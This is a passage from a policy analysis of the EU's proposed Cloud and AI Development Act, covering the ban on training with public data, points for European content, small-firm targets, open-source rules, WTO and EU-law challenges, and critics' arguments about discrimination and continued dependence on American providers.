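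Under Annex III, auditors should ask, from level 2 upwards, for records showing that "the build, test and release locations are in the EU". This probably concerns models that a provider builds or adapts with its customers' data, because the item appears under the rule on training with public data. "Build" could also be read to include a model's original training, which would exclude every model trained outside the EU. But the Commission expects American companies to reach level 2, and it would be odd to admit their clouds but not their models.

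Legislators could settle this by stating whether models are components and, if so, which tests suit them. For level 4, they could require a European organisation to hold the weights, be free to modify them and have a tested replacement. That would protect against a shutdown without requiring every model in a military system to be European from the start, but it would protect less against behaviour that the original maker had trained into the model.

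### The ban on training with public data

Criterion (f), which is the same at levels 2, 3 and 4, bans the use of "data generated by using the audited service" to train or fine-tune AI systems operated by a third country or by a company established in one. Fine-tuning means further training that adapts an existing model to a task.

A public body has good reason to care about this, because staff may reveal in their questions what a ministry is working on, and a model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data. A provider also gains commercially from seeing how thousands of officials use its product, which could help a leading foreign company stay ahead.

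*The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report for Open Future (Warso and Irion, 2026), points out that the criterion does not explicitly cover all customer data and does not expressly restrict providers' own training within the EU.

Suppose a hospital uploads X-rays to a cloud service and doctors ask an AI system to describe them. The questions, descriptions and usage logs are data generated by using the service. The X-rays existed beforehand, so a provider could argue that the training ban does not protect them. Elsewhere in Annex II, the Commission uses the broader term "customer data", which would plainly include the X-rays.

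Other criteria close much of this gap when the training happens outside the EU. Customer data must normally stay in the EU, and a foreign-controlled provider at level 2 must prevent companies outside the EU from accessing it. An American parent company therefore could not simply copy the X-rays to Seattle and train a model there.

Training inside the EU is the larger gap. A French cloud company could use the hospital's data to train its own model without breaching criterion (f). The Irish subsidiary of an American company apparently could too, because the ban depends on where the operator is established, not on who controls it. If the subsidiary then sent the finished model to its parent, the parent would be operating an AI system trained on the data, which the ban seems to forbid. But the subsidiary could argue that it was the operator when the training took place. Extending the ban to companies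 "subject to the control" of a third country, a phrase the Commission uses in the next criterion, would remove that argument.

Level 1 has no training ban. Contracts and data-protection law would still limit what a provider could do with personal data, but a town using a level 1 chatbot would have to negotiate its own protection for any other data.

Annex III lists evidence that goes well beyond the ban. Auditors should look for contract clauses that cover data "processed or generated" through the service, which would include the X-rays. They should also look for a promise that the provider processes data only to deliver the service, and not to improve it, to enhance a model or for "any other secondary purpose". That would rule out training by European providers too. The provider should also be able to show, record by record, what it has used the data for.

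If auditors insisted on all this, few gaps would remain above level 1. But the list is only indicative, and the criterion is in Annex II. A provider that was refused recognition because it trained its own model in Lyon could argue that the auditor had demanded evidence of compliance with a rule that does not exist. Moving the wording about secondary purposes into the criterion would be safer.

Criterion (f) is also too broad in one respect. Data generated by using the service must not leave the EU "in any case", whereas the general data rule at levels 2 and 3 lets the public body require otherwise. Read literally, the criterion would stop a ministry from emailing its embassy in Washington, because the email is data generated by using the service. The Commission presumably wants to stop the provider from exporting such data for its own purposes, not to stop the ministry from sending the email.

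Warso and Irion would ban training or fine-tuning any AI system on customer data unless the public body explicitly authorised it. The ban would apply equally to European and foreign providers and cover both uploaded files and usage logs. A hospital could still agree to help train a diagnostic model, which matters because the Commission also wants to develop AI from high-quality public-sector data. European providers would lose some data they might otherwise use freely, but the proposal contains no justification for giving a hospital less control over its X-rays when the company training on them is European.

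### Points for European content

Besides the assurance levels, which determine who may bid, European content could affect who wins under Article 32. In tenders for "innovative cloud computing services and AI systems", contracting authorities would have to award points for a bidder's contribution to a European cloud and AI industry, which the Commission calls Union added value. The article covers AI systems as such, so it would apply even if the buyer planned to run the system on its own servers. Eubelius notes that it would apply whatever the value of the contract.

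The buyer would assess four things:

- how far the bidder strengthens the EU's digital supply chain, for example by using software or hardware designed or made there
- how far it has integrated technology developed in the EU, including the results of EU-funded research, standards, software and AI models
- whether the innovation needed for the service contributes to secure supply and to a European cloud and AI industry
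- whether it delivers the service, as far as feasible, on important computing, storage and network hardware designed or made in the EU.

These criteria reward the European content of a service, regardless of who owns the provider. An American cloud provider could earn points by offering a French model on servers assembled in the EU, while a German reseller of American software might earn very few. They are also the only purchasing rules that expressly take account of where a model comes from. Hardware counts too, although it does not affect the assurance level.

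Because the criteria overlap, European software could earn points both for strengthening the supply chain and for integrating EU technology, and a buyer would need to avoid counting it twice. Where European equipment is not feasible, foreign hardware can count towards the hardware criterion if it contributes to secure supply and a European industry. The Commission does not explain how an imported processor might do that. Many bidders would rely on this option, since Europe makes few of the processors that AI needs.

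Article 32 also requires a link between the points and the subject of the contract. A bidder should therefore earn points for European software in the service it offers, but not for an unrelated research centre in Spain. This requirement may be hard to reconcile with rewarding a bidder's contribution to a whole industry.

#### Which services are "innovative"

The word "innovative" could exclude much of what public bodies buy. Ordinary storage and email are hardly new, and a buyer who disliked the criterion could describe most purchases as routine. The proposal does not define the word. General EU procurement law defines innovation as introducing a new or significantly improved product, service or process, but this leaves open whether the service must be new to the market or only to the buyer.

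It is also unclear whether "innovative" applies to AI systems or only to cloud services. Recital 67 omits the word and refers to tenders for cloud services and AI systems in general. Under that wording, a town renewing its email contract would have to award points for European content. The article would prevail over the recital, but legislators need to decide which scope they want, because the difference could affect most of the market.

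#### When European content decides the contract

Article 32 requires the criterion to be "ancillary and not decisive in the award of the contract" but gives no number. In Recital 67, the Commission suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120, or 12.5%. William Fry calls this a capped weighting, and Agence Europe reported that the criterion would account for 15 points, but a buyer could choose 3 points, or choose 20 without breaking a fixed limit.

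The following illustration uses invented scores and the suggested maximum:

| | Bidder A | Bidder B |
|---|---|---|
| **Price and quality (out of 105)** | 90 | 82 |
| **Union added value (out of 15)** | 2 | 12 |
| **Total (out of 120)** | 92 | 94 |

Bidder A scores eight points higher than Bidder B on price and quality, but Bidder B scores ten points higher on European content and so wins the contract by two points.

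The cost of such a result depends on how the buyer scores prices. Suppose price is worth 50 of the 105 points, the cheapest bid gets all 50, and a bid that costs twice as much gets 25. If A and B were equal on quality, B's ten-point lead on European content would let it charge almost 25% more than A and still win. With a lead of 15 points, the largest possible, it could charge almost 43% more.

European content decided the contract in the illustration, in the everyday sense that a different bidder would have won without it. Eubelius argues that even a weighting of 15 points can be decisive, since a buyer cannot predict how far apart the bids will be on price and quality. The closer the bids are, the more often a few points will decide the winner. This could happen regularly if the assurance levels lead suppliers to offer similar services.

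Bidder A might therefore go to court and argue that the buyer broke Article 32. If the court agreed, buyers would have to award the criterion's points but could never let them change a result, even to break a tie.

More plausibly, "not decisive" describes the criterion's weight in the scoring, not its effect in a particular tender. Recital 67 supports this reading, since it refers to the "primacy" of technical and financial criteria and calls for European content to remain subordinate to them. The illustration meets that condition even though B wins, because price and quality carry 105 of the 120 points. This reading gives the criterion some purpose, but it means that a bidder with the best price and quality can still lose because of European content.

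A fixed maximum weighting for European content would be clearer than the article's present wording. Buyers would know how many points they could award, and courts would not have to ask whether those points had changed the result. If legislators want European content never to displace a better bid, they should make it optional information and drop the points. Foreign bidders may challenge such preferences under trade agreements, whatever the weighting.

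### Small firms and joint purchasing

Article 33 would require member states to aim to award at least 25% of their cloud and AI procurement to innovative small and medium-sized companies. In Recital 68, the European Commission describes a much smaller target, 25% of the procedures for buying innovation, and does not require the companies to be innovative.

Suppose a country awards 400 cloud and AI contracts worth €1 billion in a year, 40 of them through innovation procedures. Article 33 does not specify whether its target for small firms concerns value or number of contracts, so they should receive either €250 million or 100 contracts. Under the recital, ten contracts would be enough. Governments would have to report both the number of contracts small firms won and their share of the total value.

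The target would not reserve contracts. Governments would have to explain in their national cloud and AI strategies how they intended to reach it and report each year on small firms' participation, but the article sets no penalty for missing it. The firms would not have to be European or use European technology, so a small company that resold an American cloud service could count if it qualified as innovative. The target might bring more suppliers into public tenders but do little to reduce dependence on the hyperscalers.

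Many public bodies have little bargaining power and few specialists who can write a tender for cloud services. Articles 37 to 40 would allow joint purchasing, in which the Commission buys data centre services, cloud services, software and AI systems for them. The Commission could negotiate a framework contract for these bodies to order from, or buy services itself and resell them. An authority that bought this way would count as having complied with EU procurement law, so it would not have to run its own full tender.

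The Commission would first need an agreement with at least two member states. A town could take part even if its national government did not, as long as it met conditions set by a steering committee of the Commission and the participating states. These conditions could include a minimum size or purchase. Participants would pay fees to cover the costs, and no public body would have to join.

Eubelius describes this role for the Commission as rather unusual in EU procurement law and doubts whether one framework contract can suit very different projects. The effect on European suppliers is also uncertain. A single large contract could give a European provider enough steady demand to justify new data centres, but it could also favour the hyperscalers, which can serve thousands of offices at once. Dividing purchases into smaller lots would help smaller providers but reduce the bargaining power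 that joint purchasing is meant to create.

### What "open source first" requires

Article 41 has the phrase "open source first" in its title, but the obligation in its text is much weaker than the phrase suggests. *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*, a briefing by the American law firm Jones Day, treats the article as an "open source first" procurement principle and a structural preference that challenges sellers of proprietary software.

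Article 41 would require the EU and its member states to take measures to "encourage" public bodies to use open standards and open-source components when they build cloud and AI systems. It would allow for functionality, security, total cost and other objective criteria. The duty would fall on governments, which could arguably meet it with guidance and training. A ministry choosing between two office suites would not have to prefer the open-source one, give it extra points or explain a decision to reject it.

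Recital 84 refers to an obligation "to conduct an open-source assessment", but the chapter on open source contains no such obligation. The reference may be left over from an earlier, stricter draft. The chapter does require a public body that releases its own software under an open-source licence to do so through a catalogue connected to a central EU one, but the body can choose not to release the software.

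Warso and Irion recommend turning Article 41's duty to encourage into a real "open source first" rule, which implies that the article does not yet contain one. Jones Day's account of the wider policy is better supported. National strategies would have to include support for cloud technology built on open hardware and software, and the EU's separate open-source strategy includes €2 billion of investment and aims for 30 million users of open-source collaboration tools by 2030. Funding and usable products could shift public demand towards open source more than Article 41 would.

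### Computing time for European frontier AI

Articles 8 and 9 would support European frontier AI, which the European Commission defines as general-purpose models or systems that approach, reach or exceed the state of the art. The Commission could give priority status to pioneering projects chosen through open calls if at least three member states took part and pooled computing time. The EU would then at least match their combined contribution, as far as its share of time on Europe's jointly funded supercomputers allowed. The articles provide no dedicated budget, although existing research programmes could contribute money. No public body would have to buy the resulting models, but a bidder that used one could earn points for Union added value because the criteria reward technology from EU-funded research.

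## The case that the rules discriminate against foreign suppliers

The assurance levels and the points for European content would both make it harder for some foreign companies to win public contracts in the EU. Most of those who call this discriminatory are based outside the EU, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. One of the sharpest critics is the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. On 8 June 2026, associations from Australia, Canada and Japan joined CCIA's European branch in writing to the EU's telecoms ministers. In CCIA's *Joint statement by international industry associations* (2026), they object to judging a vendor by its "corporate structure, jurisdictional exposure, or geographic origin".

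### Ownership as a test of security

CCIA's main argument, set out in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) on the day the proposal appeared, is that the Commission would exclude trusted providers because of where they are headquartered. CCIA wants "verifiable technical security criteria" instead. The US Chamber of Commerce agrees. In *Europe's Tech Sovereignty Gamble*, Heiber, Torres and Bradley (2026) argue that governments need vendors that give them control over their systems, and that a vendor's nationality is a poor guide to whether it will. They say the proposal turns a legitimate security aim into industrial policy for national champions.

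OVHcloud, a French provider, supports the argument that the rules discriminate, because its experience shows that European ownership does not guarantee protection from foreign orders. *Balancing sovereignty and innovation*, by the law firm CMS, describes how a Canadian court ordered OVHcloud's Canadian subsidiary to hand over customers' account data. The company had argued that the data was stored outside Canada and that the subsidiary could not access it. Kenneth Propp, writing on Lawfare, adds that OVHcloud has publicly acknowledged complying with the US CLOUD Act.

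The European Commission anticipated part of this problem, and its proposal would require European providers to separate their foreign subsidiaries at level 2 and above. But a French company that did so could qualify for level 3, while an American company that separated its European business just as thoroughly could not. The best justification for this difference is that a parent company can replace its subsidiary's managers, but a subsidiary cannot replace its parent's.

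The Commission's main reply is that foreign-owned companies can qualify at levels 1 and 2, where it expects 90% of public use cases to fall. The law firm Pinsent Masons also thinks the hyperscalers' existing services are likely to fit both levels. CCIA's claim that "no international provider could possibly satisfy" the framework is therefore exaggerated, at least for level 1.

Level 2 is less certain. An American-owned provider would have to show that it could not comply with an American order, and Propp believes the Commission intended to put US providers in a difficult position. If auditors read the criterion strictly and no American company passed, the share open to them would fall from 90% to 70%. Propp also warns that level 1 may conflict with American rules on reporting software flaws, and mentions the law on cyber incidents. That law mainly covers attacks that have already happened,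 so the conflict is probably smaller than he suggests.

### The appeal to reciprocity

In *Sovereignty Shouldn't Mean Exclusion*, Heiber (2026) points out that the United States trusts European companies with some of its most sensitive work. Leonardo DRS, which has an Italian parent company, is the only developer of certain key components for the Navy's ballistic missile submarines. Airbus is supplying the basic architecture for 42 military communications satellites, and the French company Thales provides covers and biometric systems for electronic passports. Heiber asks the EU to give trusted American companies the same access.

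American law does take ownership into account in such cases. A foreign-owned company that wants to do classified work must usually limit its parent's influence, for example by putting American citizens with security clearances on its board. In the strictest arrangements, the parent hands its voting rights to such citizens. The Pentagon evidently thinks ownership matters, which weakens the claim that ownership is a poor guide to security. But the case against levels 3 and 4 becomes stronger, because the American government manages the risk with safeguards where the European Commission would normally exclude the company.

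Civilian cloud purchasing offers a closer comparison. FedRAMP, the US government's system for approving cloud services, also has several levels, but foreign companies can qualify for the highest. CMS lists similar schemes in Britain, Singapore and Australia that assess security controls without excluding providers for their origin. These three governments also rely heavily on American cloud companies, so the comparison is fair. But CMS does not examine whether the schemes would protect a government from a foreign order to hand over data or stop a service, which is the European Commission's main concern.

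### Whether 27 risk assessments would fragment the market

CCIA's European head, Daniel Friedlaender, calls the proposal a recipe for discrimination "in 27 different ways", because each government would carry out its own risk assessment. CCIA adds that the Commission would be telling governments to discriminate while avoiding responsibility for the result.

The Commission replies that national cloud policies and certificates already fragment the market. It says that EU-wide recognition, a common method for the risk assessments and its own power to correct those assessments would reduce the differences between member states. In Recital 64, it also asks member states not to confine data to their own territory without good reason.

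Both sides are partly right. The rules would simplify matters for suppliers by replacing many sets of criteria with one, but demand could still vary widely. The European Commission concedes in Recital 63 that differing national classifications "may undermine the consistent application" of the framework. A European-owned provider at level 3 could sell to almost everyone whatever governments decided. The remaining fragmentation would mainly affect foreign-owned companies, which explains why they complain about it most.

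### What Washington has said and done

American officials were pressing the EU over its digital rules before the Act was proposed. In December 2025, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that the July trade deal with the EU contained language against discrimination towards American digital companies, according to Bloomberg's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025). A week later, Bloomberg's *US Trade Wars Look Set to Ensnare Services Economy* (2025) described American threats against DHL, Siemens, Spotify and other European service companies. At a congressional hearing recorded in *Jamieson Greer on Not Getting Fooled by Discriminatory EU Tech Regulations* (2026), a member of Congress told Greer that the coming Cloud and AI Development Act was one of several measures that disproportionately hit American companies.

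The first official reaction to the published text came on 5 June, when Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, said he was worried that Europe was trying to decouple from American technology, but that he had not yet studied the plans in detail (华侨网, *美大使急喊*, 2026, in Chinese). By late June, according to Propp, American cloud companies had privately taken their concerns to the US Commerce Department, which had quietly begun talking to its European counterparts.

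In July, President Trump announced plans to investigate the EU's digital practices under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. This law lets the US government impose tariffs, fees or other restrictions in response to foreign practices it finds unfair to American commerce. ITIF, a Washington think tank that supports the investigation, says in its statement *Trump Admin Is Right to Use Section 301* (2026) that the announcement followed a letter from 25 members of the House of Representatives.

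The cloud proposal is probably not the main target. ITIF had called for such an investigation a month earlier, in *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), but based its argument on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms. The Commission has already fined Apple and Meta under that law, while no company has yet lost a contract because of the draft rules on cloud purchasing. In October, Puzder threatened "devastating" consequences over a different plan to restrict foreign companies' access to radio spectrum, as the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал reported in *Посол США пригрозив ЄС "руйнівними" наслідками* (2026).

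Still, the United States sometimes threatens retaliation before a law takes effect. Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reports that Trump threatened tariffs on EU countries that were only planning to tax digital services. The risk of retaliation is therefore real, but it is hard to say how much the cloud rules would add to it, because the EU and the United States already have so many other disputes. Supporters of the proposal can also argue that such threats are an example of the political pressure they want Europe to be able to resist.

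### What the WTO agreement promises foreign bidders

The EU is a party to the World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Government Procurement, a treaty that opens public contracts to foreign bidders. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Australia are also parties. China is not, so Chinese companies cannot rely on the treaty.

Article IV of the agreement requires public buyers to treat suppliers from other parties no less favourably than domestic ones. It also bars them from treating one locally established supplier worse than another because of its "degree of foreign affiliation or ownership". An American company's Irish subsidiary is a locally established supplier, and level 3 would exclude it because its owner is American. Level 3 therefore appears to breach Article IV unless an exception applies or the purchase falls outside the agreement.

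Many purchases fall outside the agreement, which covers only the buyers and services that each party has listed, and only contracts above certain values. In the EU, the thresholds are about €140,000 for central government and €216,000 for most regional and local bodies. The EU's list includes computer services, a category that predates the cloud but includes data processing. The EU has favoured a broad reading of that category in trade agreements.

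The EU also limits its promises according to what other countries offer. It withholds some local procurement from American suppliers, and it opens each service to another country's companies only to the extent that country does the same. In a dispute, lawyers would first have to establish whether the American commitments include cloud computing. A large contract with a national tax authority is much more likely to be covered than a contract for a town library's catalogue.

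### How a panel would judge level 3

In Recital 64, the European Commission relies on Article III:2(a) of the WTO procurement agreement, which allows measures "necessary to protect public morals, order or safety". Such measures must not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or be a disguised restriction on trade. No WTO panel has ruled on this exception, but panels have often interpreted almost identical wording in the agreements on goods and services.

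A panel deciding whether level 3 is necessary would weigh how important the public interest is, how much the rule helps to protect it and how far the rule restricts trade. It would then ask whether a less restrictive measure could give the same protection. Keeping police files out of foreign hands is plainly an important interest, so the argument would mostly be about the alternatives.

China lost a case on this point in 2009. It allowed only certain state-owned companies to import books and films, saying that they had to screen the content to protect public morals. The Appellate Body, which then heard WTO appeals, found that the Chinese government could check the content itself without controlling who owned the importer. An American lawyer would argue that level 2 is a similar alternative, because banning foreign ownership adds little if an auditor can confirm that an American-owned provider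 is unable to hand over data or stop a service.

The Commission could answer that each government may choose how much risk to accept. Level 2 relies on safeguards that might fail, and a state could reasonably refuse to take that risk with its most sensitive files. This argument is good if level 3 covers a small number of activities, but it would be much weaker if governments put a large share of their work there. The legal defence therefore depends partly on risk assessments that nobody has yet carried out.

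An earlier WTO case suggests the EU could struggle to defend the rules. In 2018, a panel examined an EU energy law that required gas network operators under foreign control to pass an additional security test. The EU defended the test on public order grounds and lost. It appealed, but the Appellate Body stopped functioning before deciding the case, so the panel's ruling never became binding. Level 3 would go further than the gas law, because it would normally exclude foreign-owned providers altogether rather than subject them to an extra test.

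A government can lose a trade case over a necessary measure if it applies the measure unevenly. In 2005, the Appellate Body accepted that American bans on internet gambling were necessary to protect public morals and public order. The United States still lost, because it had not shown that the bans also applied to domestic companies taking online bets on horse races. The cloud proposal could face a similar objection, because a European provider with a large American business can reach level 3 even though it is exposed to some of the same American laws. The provider's duty to separate its American subsidiary helps the Commission answer this objection, provided auditors enforce it strictly.

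The rules for associated countries are harder to defend, because two of the conditions concern market access rather than the security of European data. In 2007, the Appellate Body rejected a Brazilian import ban on retreaded tyres, partly because Brazil exempted its regional trading partners for reasons unrelated to the health risks behind the ban. Legislators could reduce the risk of a similar ruling by removing the two trade conditions from Article 18.

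A panel looking for a disguised restriction would study the design of the rules more than political statements. Propp quotes a senior official who celebrated the launch as "Tech Liberation Day", but that remark would do less harm to the Commission's case than if the panel focused on such statements. The proposal itself, however, mixes security with industrial aims, such as strengthening Europe's cloud industry. A government may pursue both, but each ownership rule would need its own security justification.

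The agreement has a separate exception for purchases indispensable to national security or defence, which leaves more to each government's judgement than the public order exception does. It would suit a defence ministry's level 4 systems better, but the Commission does not mention it in Recital 64.

### Level 1 and the points for European content

The Commission would find it difficult to justify Level 1 to a panel under the public order exception. It would have to argue that the rule was necessary to protect public order, but Article 30 applies Level 1 to bodies whose activities a government has not identified as contributing to public order.

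In Recital 64, the Commission describes level 1 as a baseline that makes the whole public sector less vulnerable to foreign access and disruption. This is partly reasonable, because thousands of unimportant services could cause serious trouble if they all failed together. But level 1 has no criterion on foreign orders to interrupt a service, and the CLOUD Act can still apply to data stored in the EU. A panel would probably find that the rule contributed little to its stated purpose.

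A better defence of level 1 is that it does not discriminate and so needs no exception. Apart from the clause on software flaws, it imposes the same conditions on every provider and allows foreign owners. However, under the agreement, buyers may set only conditions for taking part that are essential to show that a supplier can do the job. A small Canadian company that serves its customers well from Toronto could argue that a company and servers in the EU are not essential for running a library catalogue. Legislators could address this by making it easier for public bodies to waive the location rules for low-risk services.

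Union added value is the part of the proposal most open to the charge of discrimination. The procurement agreement bars buyers from imposing "offsets" or even taking them into account. It defines offsets as conditions that encourage local development, such as the use of domestic content. Article 32 would require buyers to award points for software and hardware designed or made in the EU, which comes very close to that definition.

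The Commission replies that the points are few and must not decide the contract, but the agreement makes no exception for small preferences. The Commission also does not link these points to public order in Recital 67. It could try to do so by arguing that European components make supply more secure. Brazil made a similar argument when it defended tax breaks for locally made digital equipment as a way of bringing technology to more people. In 2017, a WTO panel accepted that aim but found that favouring local production was not necessary to achieve it. The safest solution would be to award the points only in contracts that the agreement does not cover.

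Whether the EU faces a binding ruling may depend as much on which country brings a case as on the law. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. The United States has also shown more interest in tariffs than in WTO litigation. Japan, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom have agreed with the EU on a substitute appeals procedure, so any of them could obtain a binding ruling. Their industry associations' complaints therefore deserve more attention than the size of their cloud companies would suggest.

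### Whether the EU has the power to adopt the rules

A company or government could also challenge the law in the EU's own courts. The proposal rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, a single-market article that does not give the EU a general power to regulate. A measure based on it must remove real obstacles to trade or serious distortions of competition, or prevent ones that are likely to arise, and differences between national laws are not enough on their own. In 2000, the Court of Justice annulled a ban on tobacco advertising because parts of it, such as the ban on advertising on ashtrays and parasols in hotels, did nothing to help trade between member states.

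The common criteria and EU-wide recognition should pass this test, since they would spare providers repeated national audits. The duty to buy recognised services is more debatable, because it would create restrictions in countries that now have none. The Commission can argue that a common minimum keeps national rules from diverging. CCIA's fragmentation argument is relevant here too, because if the 27 risk assessments made national markets more different, they would undermine the legal basis as well as the policy.

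Article 173(3), on industrial competitiveness, excludes "any harmonisation of the laws and regulations of the Member States". The same part of the Treaty also rules out industrial measures that could distort competition. Article 173(3) can support research projects and computing time for AI developers. It could not on its own support a duty on every public buyer to award points for European content, because that would harmonise procurement rules for an industrial purpose. The duty would have to rest on Article 114, and it is not obvious which obstacle to trade inside the EU the duty would remove.

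The European Commission combines the two articles because the proposal has two aims, a working single market and a stronger industry. Parliament and the Council adopted the EU's first Chips Act under the same two articles in 2023. This shows that the combination is politically acceptable, but not that every provision of the cloud proposal fits under one article or the other.

A critic could also say that the Commission should have included Article 207, which covers trade policy, in the proposal's legal basis. In 2024 the Court held, in a case about the Turkish construction company Kolin, that foreign bidders' access to public contracts belongs to that field. The conditions for associated countries look very much like trade policy, because they make access depend on reciprocal market opening. Legislators could add Article 207 fairly easily, since it uses the same voting procedure. But doing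 so would amount to conceding the foreign critics' claim that part of the framework regulates trade.

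## The case that the rules leave the dependence in place

Some critics expect the rules to shut very few American companies out of public contracts, contrary to what CCIA and its allies fear. The fullest version of this case came in November 2026 from Zuzanna Warso of Open Future, a think tank on open technology and public digital infrastructure, and Kristina Irion, who teaches information law at the University of Amsterdam. They conclude that the proposal is "likely to preserve the status quo".

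The Commission's own figures support this argument. It expects only 10% of public use cases to need levels 3 and 4, which are reserved for European-controlled providers, and values that demand at about €4.5 billion a year by 2030. The University of Amsterdam's *EU plan for cloud and AI falls short on digital autonomy* (2026) puts the EU's spending on mostly American IT products and services at €264 billion a year. The reserved demand would be less than 2% of that sum, although the sum covers far more than public cloud contracts.

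Other observers expect a larger effect. Propp, on Lawfare, describes the proposal as "squarely aimed at" the American companies' position in the European market. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argues that the proposal gives governments incentives to move more work towards the highest levels. If they did, the 10% estimate would be too low and the critics' main complaint would be much weaker.

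### Activities that no government has to assess

Warso and Irion object that the public order threshold in Article 29 would put about 70% of public activity at level 1 without anyone assessing how sensitive the data is or how much harm foreign access or an interruption could do.

The wording partly answers this, because governments must consider those factors "in carrying out their risk assessments", and identifying the activities is part of the assessment. A careful government would therefore look at the data before leaving an activity off its list, but it could not add an activity just because the data was sensitive.

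In Recital 24, for example, the European Commission names education, alongside healthcare, as a sector that processes "critical data". Yet education appears in neither annex of NIS2. A government could therefore assign pupils' records to a higher level, even if they included psychologists' reports, only if it could treat its schools as part of the public administration.

The best defence of the threshold is legal. The Commission relies on public order to justify excluding foreign bidders under the WTO procurement agreement, so it needs a link between public order and the exclusion. It also argues in Recital 52 that the assessment keeps the restrictions proportionate.

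Warso and Irion would remove the threshold or, if it stays, define public order broadly. Without the threshold, governments would have to assess every public activity that uses the cloud, and could choose a higher level for reasons such as privacy. The assessments would take much more work, and the EU would need another justification for excluding foreign companies from contracts that the WTO agreement covers.

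A definition broad enough to include library loans would still formally rest on public order, but EU courts might reject it. They accept public order as a reason to restrict economic freedoms only when there is a genuine and serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. A broad definition also would not help schools, because the list of fields is a separate condition.

### Whether a town may demand level 3

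Warso and Irion also warn that the framework could become a maximum for sovereignty requirements instead of a minimum, which would stop a public body from asking for more protection than its assigned level. In the University of Amsterdam's announcement, Irion says the proposal "could even prevent public sector organisations from consciously choosing a European alternative". She is particularly concerned about the Netherlands, which is trying to reduce its dependence on large technology companies.

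A town may want to move its staff email to a provider that no American company controls. Articles 29 and 30 do not directly state whether the town may require level 3 in its tender if the national government has not put the town's activities on its public order list. The rest of the European Commission's text contains evidence for both answers, but some of that evidence is in the explanatory memorandum, an introduction to the proposal that would have no legal force.

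| Passage | Wording or rule | Supports |
|---|---|---|
| **Article 30(2)** | Bodies off the list "shall use" services recognised as having "a Union assurance level 1" | Ceiling |
| **Article 30(3)** | Bodies on the list may buy at "level 2, 3 or 4" | Ceiling, by contrast with the rule for other bodies |
| **Memorandum, on the choice of a regulation** | The aim is to "fully harmonise" the framework for cloud services | Ceiling |
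| **Memorandum, on Article 30** | Level 1 is "a minimum requirement" | Minimum |
| **Recital 64** | Level 1 is a "minimum assurance level" and a "baseline" | Minimum |
| **Article 20** | A service at a higher level must meet all the criteria of the lower ones | Minimum |

The town could almost certainly accept a level 3 bid that won on price and quality. The strictest reading of the rule would require the town to refuse it, but that makes little sense because a level 3 service has already met every level 1 criterion. William Fry reads the rule as requiring "at least the baseline", and Inside Global Tech likewise treats level 1 as the entry requirement for suppliers.

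Requiring level 3 is different because it prevents companies that don't meet it from bidding. Article 30 neither forbids nor authorises such a requirement. The town would have to rely on general procurement law, which does not allow buyers to restrict competition without good reason. An American company's Irish subsidiary could argue that EU legislators had already decided which activities justify excluding foreign-owned bidders, and that the town's email was not one of them.

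The subsidiary could also rely on the freedom of companies established in one member state to do business in another. In 2023, the Court of Justice ruled against Hungary for blocking the sale of a quarry company to a Hungarian buyer whose group had a parent in Bermuda. Hungary had cited the security of gravel and sand supplies, which the Court did not consider a fundamental interest of society. A town's email is more sensitive than those supplies, but the town would have to explain why its email needed protection that the government had not thought necessary.

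The town could more easily defend conditions that address particular risks. It could ask to hold the encryption keys itself, or require a tested plan for moving the mailboxes to another product. It could also award quality points for such protections, which would let American-owned bidders compete. A bidder would have only a weak argument that full harmonisation rules out these conditions too, because harmonising what a provider must prove to earn a level does not determine what else a customer may ask for.

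Irion's warning therefore goes too far if it means that a town could not choose a European service. It is more convincing about a town that insists on one, because that could bring a lawsuit, a risk many towns would avoid. A national law requiring level 3 for every town would be even more open to legal challenge, since it would replace the EU's classification with its own.

A sympathetic government could add municipal email to its public order list, but Article 29 lets the Commission set another level whenever the chosen one is "not appropriate". That could mean too high as well as too low, so the Commission could impose a ceiling.

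Warso and Irion recommend letting public bodies require higher levels for more than public order activities. Legislators could do this by changing the requirement to "at least" level 1 and allowing any public body to require more if it can justify it. This would remove the argument from full harmonisation, but the EU would still be bound by the WTO agreement, so the change would help most with small contracts that the agreement does not cover.

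### Many separate risks and one shared supplier

Warso and Irion also object that the Commission presents reliance on foreign providers as a question of sovereignty but regulates it as a matter of information security. A security assessment covers what could go wrong with a particular activity and how much harm would follow, so it can miss a danger that comes from many customers using the same supplier.

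For example, a government might reasonably decide that no single town's email matters to public order. But if a thousand towns use Microsoft, one foreign order could disrupt them all on the same day. The Commission could reply that it can add other factors to its common method for the assessments, so it could tell governments to consider how many bodies share a provider. Article 29 does not require it to do so.

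Anti-monopoly campaigners raised a similar objection before the proposal appeared. In its 2025 submission to the Commission, the Open Markets Institute wrote that the act would be "a failure" if it did not address the dominance of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In *Open Markets Submits Recommendations on Cloud and AI Development Act*, the institute adds that the law could entrench the monopolies it ought to break up. In *Ireland is the cautionary tale for Europe’s Cloud and AI Development Act*, the Balanced Economy Project describes the dependence as a problem of both sovereignty and monopoly power. On this view, replacing an American monopoly with a European one would solve only the sovereignty problem.

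The European Commission replies that other laws deal with market power. The Data Act makes it easier to switch providers, and the Digital Markets Act can impose duties on companies that control important gateways to customers. In November 2025, the Commission opened two investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should be subject to those duties. A third investigation concerns whether the Digital Markets Act suits the cloud market. No cloud provider was subject to those duties when the Commission published its proposal in June 2026.

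This division of work is sensible, since a procurement law is poorly suited to policing unfair licences or prices. But the Commission concedes that the Data Act "does not build the road" to a more sovereign cloud sector, and says the Digital Markets Act does not promote the use of sovereign services. If the proposal also leaves most public demand open to the current suppliers, none of the three laws would do much to change their share.

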